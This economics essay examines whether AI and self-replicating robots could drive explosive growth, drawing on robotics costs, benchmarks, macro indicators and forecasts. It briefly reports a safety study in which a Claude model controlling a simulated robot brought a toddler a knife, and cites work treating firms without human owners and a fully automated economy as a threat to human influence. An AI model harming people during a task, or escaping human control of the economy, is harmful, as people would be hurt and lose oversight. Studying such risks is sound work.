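Suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of output and spend 95% of their pay, while owners earn the other 40 and spend 40% of it. Consumption is 73, and investment makes up the other 27. Now suppose automation changes the split to 20 for workers and 80 for owners. Consumption drops to 51, so investment has to rise to 49 for firms to sell everything they produce. If firms still want to invest only 27, they cut production. With the same split of income, output falls to about 55, where saving again equals investment.

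But if firms do want to invest 49, the same change in income produces a boom. Robots that paid for themselves within months would give firms a strong reason to borrow and build. A slump therefore seems much more likely when automation replaces workers without making new investment very profitable. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a column about a model by the economists Fornaro and Wolf, argues that government and central bank policy may determine whether AI causes a boom or a slump. Central banks can encourage investment by cutting interest rates, and governments can tax owners and give the money to people who will spend it.

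Demand would fall short for long only if owners ran out of things to want, for themselves or anyone else. The world as a whole is far from that point. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output that doubled every 20 months would grow tenfold in five and a half years. However, income might go only to people with few unmet needs, leaving everyone else unable to buy what they need.

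A preference for human services could also slow GDP growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. One of their reasons is that AI systems might own property and make their own purchases, so people might not be the only consumers.

### Growth without consumers

An economy could in principle keep growing without any human consumption if firms traded only with one another and reinvested what they earned. Steelmakers would sell to robot makers, robot makers to mines, and mines to steelmakers.

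*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes how competition might shift capital to firms that pay nothing to households. Firms that pay profits to households have less to invest, so firms with no human owners, or owned only by other firms, could outgrow them. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal capital, annual output is half of capital (A = 0.5), and capital depreciates by 6% a year. One group pays a fifth of its output to households, reinvests the rest and grows by 34% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 44%. With continuous compounding, the first group's share of all capital falls from 50% to 12% after 20 years and to less than 1% after 50.

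The households wouldn't necessarily be poorer, because their own firms would still grow by 34% a year, but they would lose if the other firms outbid them for land, energy and minerals. The process also depends on laws that let firms exist without human owners and keep everything they make. Governments could tax such firms or refuse to recognise them, but this might get harder as the firms grew.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats a fully automated economy as a danger to human survival. If machines could maintain and expand the economy by themselves, people would have nothing to offer in trade and so would lose their influence over it. The economy's resource use and waste could then harm them, even if no firm intended it.

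Growth of this kind would count towards GDP because GDP includes investment. But *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that GDP measures production and is not a theory of value. A thousand times more steel mills would be worth nothing to people if the mills only ever supplied other mills.

They might be worth a lot if people could later switch them to making homes and medicines, as the planner in Binder's model eventually switches to shoes. So a period with little consumption can be good for people, provided that someone who cares about them keeps control of the machines and eventually makes the switch. (If AI systems had experiences of their own, their consumption might matter as well.)

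### Would competition force people to reinvest?

Binder expects the countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. He points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. Differences in saving have a similar effect. If one country doubles its industry every ten months and another invests half as much and doubles every 20 months, the first has eight times as much industry after five years.

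This is a good reason to expect high investment in an arms race, but a country that feared attack would have to divert some output from growth to weapons such as drones and warships, which don't make more machines. Rivals might also agree to slow down, although each would have to trust that the other wasn't secretly building more factories.

Competition between companies puts less pressure on total saving than it may appear to. A company can finance its growth by selling shares or borrowing instead of using its own profits, so its shareholders can spend their dividends while other people supply the new capital. Competition pushes companies to use investment well, but households and governments still decide how much of the economy's income to save.

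Countries already differ a great deal in how much they invest, but those that invest most haven't left the others permanently behind, partly because of diminishing returns. Self-replicating capital would remove those diminishing returns, so a low-saving country might face more pressure than such countries have in the past.

Even so, a country could resist the pressure to cut consumption and still grow fast. Binder estimates that a country consuming half its output would fall behind a rival that consumed almost nothing, but its own industry would still double about every two years.

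## How close machines are to building machines without people

An industrial explosion can't start until machines do every job between the mine and the finished robot. In December 2026, machines do much of the work at most of these stages, but people still work at all of them. The number of people left on a site is a useful measure of progress, as long as it includes repair crews, contractors and the people who built the site.

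### Mines, metals and transport

Machines have probably taken over driving more thoroughly than any other mining job. CiDi, a Chinese company, had shipped more than 1,900 driverless mining trucks by August 2026, according to Gonzalez's *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026) put CiDi's fleet at over 1,700 vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines. At Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Mines suit these vehicles because the owner controls the roads and can keep other traffic off them.

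Automation is also spreading to drilling and fleet management, though *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) reports that cost, regulation and a shortage of skills are slowing it. Driverless fleets still depend on skilled people. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) reports that mining companies there are retraining workers for more digital jobs.

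Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine in Western Australia uses driverless trucks, trains and drills but still needs workers. When the company approved the mine in 2018, it expected 600 permanent staff to produce 43 million tonnes of iron ore a year, or about 72,000 tonnes per worker.

Metalworks can run with very few operators because hot metal moves through them in a continuous flow. In 2017 Bloomberg reported that a new rolling mill at Donawitz in Austria needed only 14 people to make 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year, compared with up to 1,000 in a similar mill from the 1960s. However, about 300 others worked on the site in support jobs such as shipping and running its railway, and a self-replicating industry would have to automate those jobs too.

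Some of those support jobs are in transport, where progress is uneven. Robots can already do much of the work of driving, even on public roads. But drivers often also load mixed cargo, secure it and deal with breakdowns, and a driverless lorry may still need people for these tasks.

### Parts and chips

A computer-controlled machine tool can cut identical parts all night, but people usually program it, set up the next job and clear any jams. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Because the arms couldn't see or think, engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. Manufacturers can afford this for a million identical car doors, but not for the thousands of different parts in a small batch of mining equipment.

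Chip plants are about as close to factories without workers as any large industry has come. Machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repair, but that work still takes a lot of people. In 2024 the US Commerce Department expected three plants that the chipmaker TSMC was building in Arizona to create about 6,000 manufacturing jobs, or roughly 2,000 per plant. Their cost of more than $65 billion comes to around $11 million of investment per job, some 25 times the average capital per American worker.

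### Robots that build robots

The Japanese company FANUC is the usual example of robots building robots. Its 1980 plan for a robot-making plant allowed for 100 supervisors. In 2003 the magazine Business 2.0 reported that FANUC's robots were building about 50 more a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The 30-day figure is more informative than a low headcount because it gives an idea of how often the factory needs help, but it doesn't account for the work of people who make FANUC's parts and chips elsewhere.

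A newer example is the factory that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in Liuzhou in September 2026 to make humanoid robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that it can make 10,000 robots a year and one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, which is less than a year of work at one ordinary shift a day. So either the line will often stand idle or the planned output reflects limits elsewhere, such as parts, staff or customers.

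Humanoids do only the simpler part of the work in the method UBTECH calls "robots building robots". 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, reports that they load and unload pallets and carry materials. Final assembly relies on robot arms designed to work alongside people, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assisted manipulators. These manipulators normally take the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place, which suggests people still do some of the assembly.

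Agility Robotics, an American company, plans to employ 500 people at its RoboFab plant and eventually make 10,000 humanoid robots a year there. If those robots could do the staff's jobs, and each replaced four people by working almost all the time, 125 of them would be enough. The plant would make that many in less than five days, so replacing its workers would use very little of its output.

### How quickly factories could make more robots

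*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world makes and how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became much more useful.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
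| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable of these figures. Growth from such a small base is easy, and humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots may be a better guide, since companies already use them for inspection and security.

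Most parts wouldn't limit the production of humanoid robots. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made now. Supply is tightest for precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. In Denain and Rivière's calculation, a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs, and manufacturers make about 3 million of these reducers a year. If all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times as many as were made in 2025. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit.

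More dexterous robots might need three times as many reducers, which would cut the ceiling to about 170,000. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they require accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

Building factories would cause the first delay. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Denain and Rivière compare this with historical surges in demand, such as the one for American fighter planes, whose output grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and 180% a year during it.

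They then suppose that demand for robots begins to surge at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and 5–10 million seems plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. If the robots were as capable as people and worked around the clock, 10 million of them would do the work of about 40 million people. Production on that scale could transform manufacturing even without full replication.

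The estimate assumes that people design, build and run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and, Denain and Rivière estimate, 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. The staffing estimate could be far too low, because scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 by floor area gives nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people for their size, but staying within their range would require at most a sixth as many workers per square metre as RoboFab. The figures also exclude the workers who make the reducers, motors and chips.

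Robots could eventually do some of this work and speed up production, but Denain and Rivière leave out this feedback because it would start only after companies had deployed many capable robots. Their report is therefore better evidence of how quickly people could build the first generation of robots than of how quickly those robots could build the next.

### What robots can do and what they cost

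*What work can robots do?* (2026), by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is probably the most direct attempt to measure how much work today's robots can do. It counts any physical machine that senses and acts by itself as a robot, including driverless taxis and robot arms.

The index covers about 19,000 tasks in 900 American occupations. It weights each task by how much time workers spend on it and how many people do the job (최 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). It also distinguishes three settings: places designed for robots, such as assembly lines; fairly orderly places, such as warehouses; and unpredictable places, such as roads.

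Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours. Robots can do 74% of that work, or 34% of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. A robot that can fit a part on an assembly line may be useless on a building site. Together, robots and language models can do some form of about 80% of all work. The rest is highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots lack.

Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, or about one-hundredth of the work they can do. Packing is one of the few occupations where they can compete. Welding is more typical. A robot can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the results, and automating those tasks too would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

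Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, robots will take 40 years to become competitive in 10% of tasks. Prices would then be about 70% lower than today. A one-off price cut of 20% would raise the share only to 0.8%. Robots would take 53 years to become competitive in the welder's whole job, because that requires a fivefold fall in cost at the same 3% a year.

These dates depend heavily on the price trend. If prices fell by 20% a year instead, the fivefold reduction would take just over seven years and the 70% reduction about five and a half. Prices can fall that fast for new kinds of robot. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers now sell four-legged robots for as little as $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges. Anthropic's 40-year projection is therefore reasonable for the kinds of robot that firms have bought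 in the past, but it is weak evidence about a cheap general-purpose robot.

### Why one robot takes six weeks to pay for itself and another never does

Binder's payback calculation seems to contradict Anthropic's index because the two consider different robots. Anthropic prices the robots that exist, while Binder assumes a robot controlled by AI that can do all human cognitive work. His $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks because it replaces $30-an-hour labour for all 168 hours of the week.

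His price is the easiest of his assumptions to defend. Humanoids use much the same parts as cars. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. These figures cover only the machine, and a buyer may also have to pay for installation, software, repairs and someone to supervise it.

Skill and working hours matter more. The next table varies Binder's assumptions, with human labour at $30 an hour throughout.

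| Price of robot | Hours a week | Work per hour, compared with a person | Running cost per hour | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 168 | Same | None | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | 40 | Half | None | 50 weeks |
| $100,000 | 40 | Half | None | 3.2 years |
| $30,000 | 168 | Half | $10 | 36 weeks |
| $30,000 | 168 | Half | $15 | Never |

A robot that works half as fast as a person saves only $15 an hour in labour. If computing, repairs and supervision cost that much, the robot isn't worth having even if it is free.

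Real costs can be that high. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, contrasts a widely cited projection of $2 an hour with a public filing that puts a warehouse robot's cost at about $51 an hour on a single shift. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, compares the same $2 figure with $35. Both higher figures are more than Binder's worker earns.

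Longer hours explain part of the gap. If all the warehouse robot's costs were fixed, running it for 168 hours a week instead of 40 would cut its hourly cost from $51 to about $12, though the factory or warehouse would need enough work for it at night. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper machines, installation and support.

Anthropic's welding example also helps explain the difference. Automating the whole job is expensive today partly because a welding machine can't climb a ladder, so each task may need its own equipment. A robot that could do every part of the job would spread its cost over all of them. Binder's calculation seems sound if such robots exist, but Anthropic's better describes 2026, when no such robots exist.

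### Recent robot trials

The AI that controls robots has improved quickly since the summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares control systems by their odds of outperforming an older one. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

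The two leading systems, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are general-purpose language models, and both outperform systems designed for robots. This supports Binder's argument that progress in cognitive work will carry over to physical work. There was no measurable progress on tasks that need precision for a year, and then the leading system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold in three months.

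Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks that Playground tracks on real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace continues, Playground expects that within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each task. A person earning $30 an hour would do a five-minute task for $2.50, so even that system might be too expensive for ordinary work.

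Playground's 80% threshold is also low by factory standards. A robot that handled one item a minute with 80% success would fail 96 times in an eight-hour shift, and even at 99% it would fail about five times. To run for 30 days without help, as FANUC's robots reportedly could, it would have to handle 43,200 items in a row without a failure it couldn't fix itself. A robot's ability to recover from failures may therefore matter as much as its success rate.

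AI is also learning to set up robots, which has been one of the largest costs of using them. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees with no expertise in robotics to do tasks with a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do these tasks alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do everything the human teams had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

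Models still often misunderstand what is around them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first in writing and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but a factory full of such robots would need people nearby.

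Companies are starting to order humanoids in quantity. Agility has more than $300 million in committed orders, from customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm, and Tesla has started making its Optimus robot on a former car production line in California. But Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, describes humanoids as "mostly still performing" and attributes most of the automation that is changing payrolls to wheeled machines, robot arms and software.

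### Management and engineering

A production loop without people also needs something to design the factories, order the materials and decide what to do when a delivery doesn't arrive. AI is closer to doing this work than to doing physical work, although it still needs a lot of help.

Binder says researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

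Running a factory or a supply chain is harder than completing a single task because mistakes accumulate. An agent that got 80% of tasks right would finish about a third of projects that needed five tasks in a row, unless someone caught its failures.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts than before. But even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote to check it would have taken half the working week, so human attention has become the bottleneck. An automated industry would need agents reliable enough that people could stop reading most of the agents' output.

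### Repair and construction

Repair and construction are the steps furthest from being done without people. Anthropic's index finds that today's robots can do little general repair work, even in highly controlled places. Schaal (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by scoring 19,000 tasks on features that make them hard to automate in principle, such as reliance on know-how that is hard to put into words and a shortage of data to learn from. By these scores, maintenance, construction and farming are the least automatable kinds of work, and management is among the most automatable.

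This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Reasoning that people find difficult can be easy for a machine, while reaching behind a pump to free a rusted bolt is hard for one. Repair jobs also vary more than production jobs. An assembly robot can repeat the same movement a million times, but breakdowns may each be slightly different and often happen in cramped spaces not designed for robots.

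Progress on the remaining physical work has been slow. By Anthropic's estimate, the amount of physical work beyond robots' abilities has shrunk by about 2% a year over the past half-century. That is close to the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for automation in general. At 2% a year, the quarter of physical work that robots still can't do would take about 34 years to halve. The latest benchmark results suggest that progress may now be much faster, but doing well on a benchmark's separate tasks doesn't show that a robot can do a repair job, in which it first has to find out what is wrong.

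The faster an economy grows, the larger the share of its labour that goes into construction. Rio Tinto expected to need more than 2,000 people at the peak of building Gudai-Darri, over three times the mine's permanent staff. If the mining industry grows by 2% a year, it builds about one new mine a year for every fifty in operation, and builders are a small part of its workforce. If it doubled every year, it would build a new mine for every existing one, and most of its workers would be builders. Robots that could run mines but not build them would therefore leave people to do most of the work that such fast growth requires.

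Engineers could make both jobs easier by designing for robots. Binder points out that production demands dexterity partly because people designed it around human hands, and that engineers could mount a tool directly on a robot's arm. Factories could also consist of identical modules that robots bolt together, and machines could have parts that robots swap out whole. A person or machine would still have to repair the faulty parts or make replacements, but could do so at a workbench instead of behind a pump.

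Chip making is probably the hardest industry to automate fully, because even skilled engineers can need months to install a tool and get it working. Robots can already move the wafers, but full automation would also require them to build the plant, repair its tools and make new ones.

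## What economic data and forecasts say about timing

If machines were quickly taking over the work of building machines, official statistics should start to show output per hour rising faster, more income going to the owners of capital, and computers and software making up more of the capital stock.

An input's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of income times its own growth rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that computers account for about 3% of income in American private business, so if the amount of computing that firms use grew by 30% a year, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to growth. To add nine points at the same growth rate, computers would have to account for 30% of income. Explosive growth driven by computers should therefore come with a large rise in their share of income, which has fallen since about 2000.

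### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned this kind of reasoning into tests. By a singularity he means a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy and growth rises rapidly. The final version of his paper, published in 2021, looks for six signs:

- Capital becomes a gross substitute for labour.
- Productivity growth speeds up.
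- Capital's share of income rises.
- The capital stock grows faster than output, perhaps at an increasing pace.
- Information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
- More productivity growth escapes the national accounts.

The signs to look for in economic data come from a growth model. In a typical simulation, the number of workers is fixed, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

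Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because capital and labour were still gross complements and productivity growth wasn't speeding up. The trends in capital and information technology were compatible with a singularity, but only one a century or more away. In a blog post about an earlier version, *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson noted that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. Nordhaus also found that since 1929 American consumers had tended to spend a shrinking share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest, the pattern behind Baumol's cost disease.

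These results describe an economy without today's AI. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 doesn't change the conclusions, and that the supply chains for robots and computer equipment show little evidence of an explosion driven by capital goods. They report this in a footnote about work in progress and give no figures.

### The signs in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which is updated regularly, keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio would move. The ratio might rise if machines multiply before they raise output much, but a fully automated economy would probably need less capital for each unit of output.

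The ratings on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of total factor productivity; growth of output per hour; total energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

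A "strong" rating is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Stanford researchers compare recent figures with what they would expect if each indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A trend that only continues can therefore be rated strong, and both indicators with that rating were already rising before 2019. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about two of the twelve indicators would on average get a mild rating by chance, and there would be a roughly even chance of at least one strong rating. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

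Of all official statistics, the supply-chain measures come closest to measuring self-replication. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 for the owners of its capital and spends $50 on parts. If half the money spent on parts eventually goes to workers and half to owners, owners receive $45 of the $100, a capital share of 45%. A product that needed no human work anywhere in its supply chain would have a capital share of 100%. The share for American electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

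A rise in the figure wouldn't necessarily mean that machines were replacing workers, because a chipmaker's high profits would also push it up. An industry could also reach 95% and still be unable to expand without the electricians who received the last 5%.

### Growth, productivity and pay

Growth is the only headline figure that looks unusual. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised official estimate of 25 November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But this figure covers only one quarter, in which output rose by about 1.1%. Growth also reached 4.7% in 1999, during the dot-com boom.

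Much of the growth probably comes from building AI rather than from AI doing people's work. According to a Business Today estimate that appears alongside EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the year to September. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Fortune (2026) reports that in May, Bank of America put AI's visible effect on the economy at only 0.1%, though it expected a much larger productivity boom later.

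Official figures could also mismeasure AI's effect on growth. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count huge capital outlays, and understate its wider effect on productivity. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that US growth has been about 0.3 points higher than reported because the statistics miss most of chip designer Nvidia's US income. The gap could reach two points by 2028. An error of two points could make 5% growth look like 3%, but it couldn't hide an economy that was doubling every few years.

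Output per hour shows no sign of faster growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that it grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a growth rate at the low end of the past two years' range. One likely reason is that people still use AI for very little of their work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of all work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or roughly 1.4% of all work. If AI made that work a third more productive, total output would rise by less than half a per cent.

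Labour's share of income fits the theory better. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Other estimates put labour's share at 60% or more, partly because they include what self-employed people earn. However, the share was falling long before firms used much AI, and high profits in a boom would lower it further. Trammell and Korinek think forces other than automation can easily explain the rise in capital's share up to 2025.

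As for information technology, computing and communications equipment has only regained the share of business equipment that it had in the early 2000s.

A sudden change is possible even if economic statistics show no sign of it. Trammell and Korinek point out that if AI takes over research first, theory predicts very little warning in economic data. Self-replicating capital should give more warning, because people would have to build the first robot factories with existing industry, and machinery, metals and construction would then take up a much larger part of the economy. That shift would be hard to miss, although it might take only a few years. The 2026 figures are therefore fairly good evidence that an industrial explosion hasn't begun, but poor evidence about whether one will begin in the 2030s.

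### Twice as rich or ten times as rich

Forecasts differ by much more than the data do. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, and Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions. Many economists' forecasts fall between these. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two from 2023 in which AI adds 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points.

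Moll and Imas are cautious about timing, though they call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They accept that a slightly extended version of Solow's model can produce explosive growth, because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

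Before naming a growth rate, it helps to consider how much richer people will be in 15 years. Being twice as rich would take growth of 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich would take 16.6%. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling within 15 would require about 6% a year for the other ten. This exercise helps catch careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence about AI. A tenfold rise sounds absurd mainly because no rich country has managed one in 15 years. The dispute is over whether AI could change that.

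### Five things that would have to go right

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth soon would need five assumptions to hold at once. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about a third. But they aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably speed up automation everywhere else.

*Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.* This is probably the most important of the five. Today's robots can do a lot of physical work but are rarely cheaper than people. Software adoption also takes time. Korinek and colleagues cite a late-2025 survey in which only 18% of American firms used AI.

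Measured growth slows if people spend most of their extra income on human services or scarce materials rather than on what machines make.

*Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.* Weak demand is a danger during a transition, but a much smaller one if new machines pay for themselves within months.

*AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.* To cut growth from 15% to 5%, attacks would have to destroy about 9% more of the economy's output every year, which seems unlikely. A serious attack could still slow growth by making companies afraid to connect AI to power stations and factories.

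Nobody has built self-replicating machines yet. Building them doesn't strictly require AI to automate research and technology to improve explosively, but without much faster research they might not arrive within 15 years.

### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has put money on his view, on terms agreed in August and set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if statisticians decide to count AI systems.

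At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%, so its members needn't think a growth explosion is likely, only that Moll underestimates its probability. The bet is also narrower than Moll's claim about the next 10–15 years. If growth reached 12% in 2032, or 30% in 2036, he would win the bet even though that claim was wrong.

Self-replicating capital has a very tight deadline. In Binder's model of the transition, physical output takes about four years to double after machines can do every job. For replication alone to win the bet, machines would probably have to be able to do every job by about 2031.

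### Would slow adoption or regulation stop it?

Binder complains that economists mostly avoid asking what would happen if AI could do all the cognitive work people do, and usually deny the premise instead. He cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, which he says essentially assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. His objection to the lowest forecasts is fair, but it doesn't apply to Moll and Imas, who expect AI to keep improving rapidly.

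He also argues that slow adoption can only delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years of adoption are short compared with that uncertainty. He expects adoption to be quick, since hiring an AI worker would be more like taking on a skilled employee than building a railway, and generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with new workers. Their objection is the stronger argument at present, because firms have to reorganise work around AI systems that still need checking, but it would weaken as the systems became more reliable.

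The delay could also last longer than a few years. A company can adopt a chatbot by buying a subscription, but robots require new factories, power lines and permits. These take longest at the beginning, before robots can help with construction.

Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not to stop it. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have far more industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from getting the technology, while the rewards for breaking the agreement kept growing. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and find that none decisively rules it out.

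Binder's argument is strongest for technology that any country can build by itself. Advanced chips aren't like that yet, because only ASML makes the lithography machines for them. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict an automated economy elsewhere for some time, perhaps many years, but each would have to be willing to give up an enormous gain.

### Disagreement about dates

Much of this dispute depends on when AI can do all cognitive work. If that happens by 2038 and companies take three years to adopt the AI widely, Binder's first doubling would finish around 2045. Moll and Imas's 15 years end in 2041, so both sides could be right. If the same AI arrived in 2030, with the same adoption delay, the first doubling would finish around 2037, and they couldn't both be right about output.

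The two forecasts could both be right, because Binder predicts physical output while Moll and Imas predict GDP. GDP might grow by 5% a year even while the number of machines doubled.

The remaining disagreement is about how long it will take to get from AI that can do office work to robots that can build and repair a factory. Binder thinks AI that can do every remote job could also control a robot, so the gap should be short. Moll and Imas expect messy jobs and scarce physical inputs to make it long. Growth theory can't settle this, and national accounts can't either because the economy hasn't reached the first stage.

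### How Anthropic's model reaches 15%

Moll and Imas point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues, who developed the model, assign no probabilities to its three scenarios, which run to 2030.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
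| Part of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Effect on level of GDP | small | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The extreme scenario has 15.4% growth because the amount of work done with AI rises about twentyfold in three and a half years. AI does 90% of that work without a person, and no new tasks appear for people to move into. Higher productivity accounts for about half of the growth, and a larger capital stock accounts for most of the rest.

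That second half depends on how quickly investors can supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume investors can supply more in five years than saving at past rates would allow, because computing capacity takes only a year or two to build and investors all over the world finance it. If the supply of capital is much less responsive, GDP ends up 21% higher instead of 32%.

Faster research adds almost nothing in the model, where automated researchers still depend on physical work. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and Korinek and colleagues say it probably underestimates the effect of faster research.

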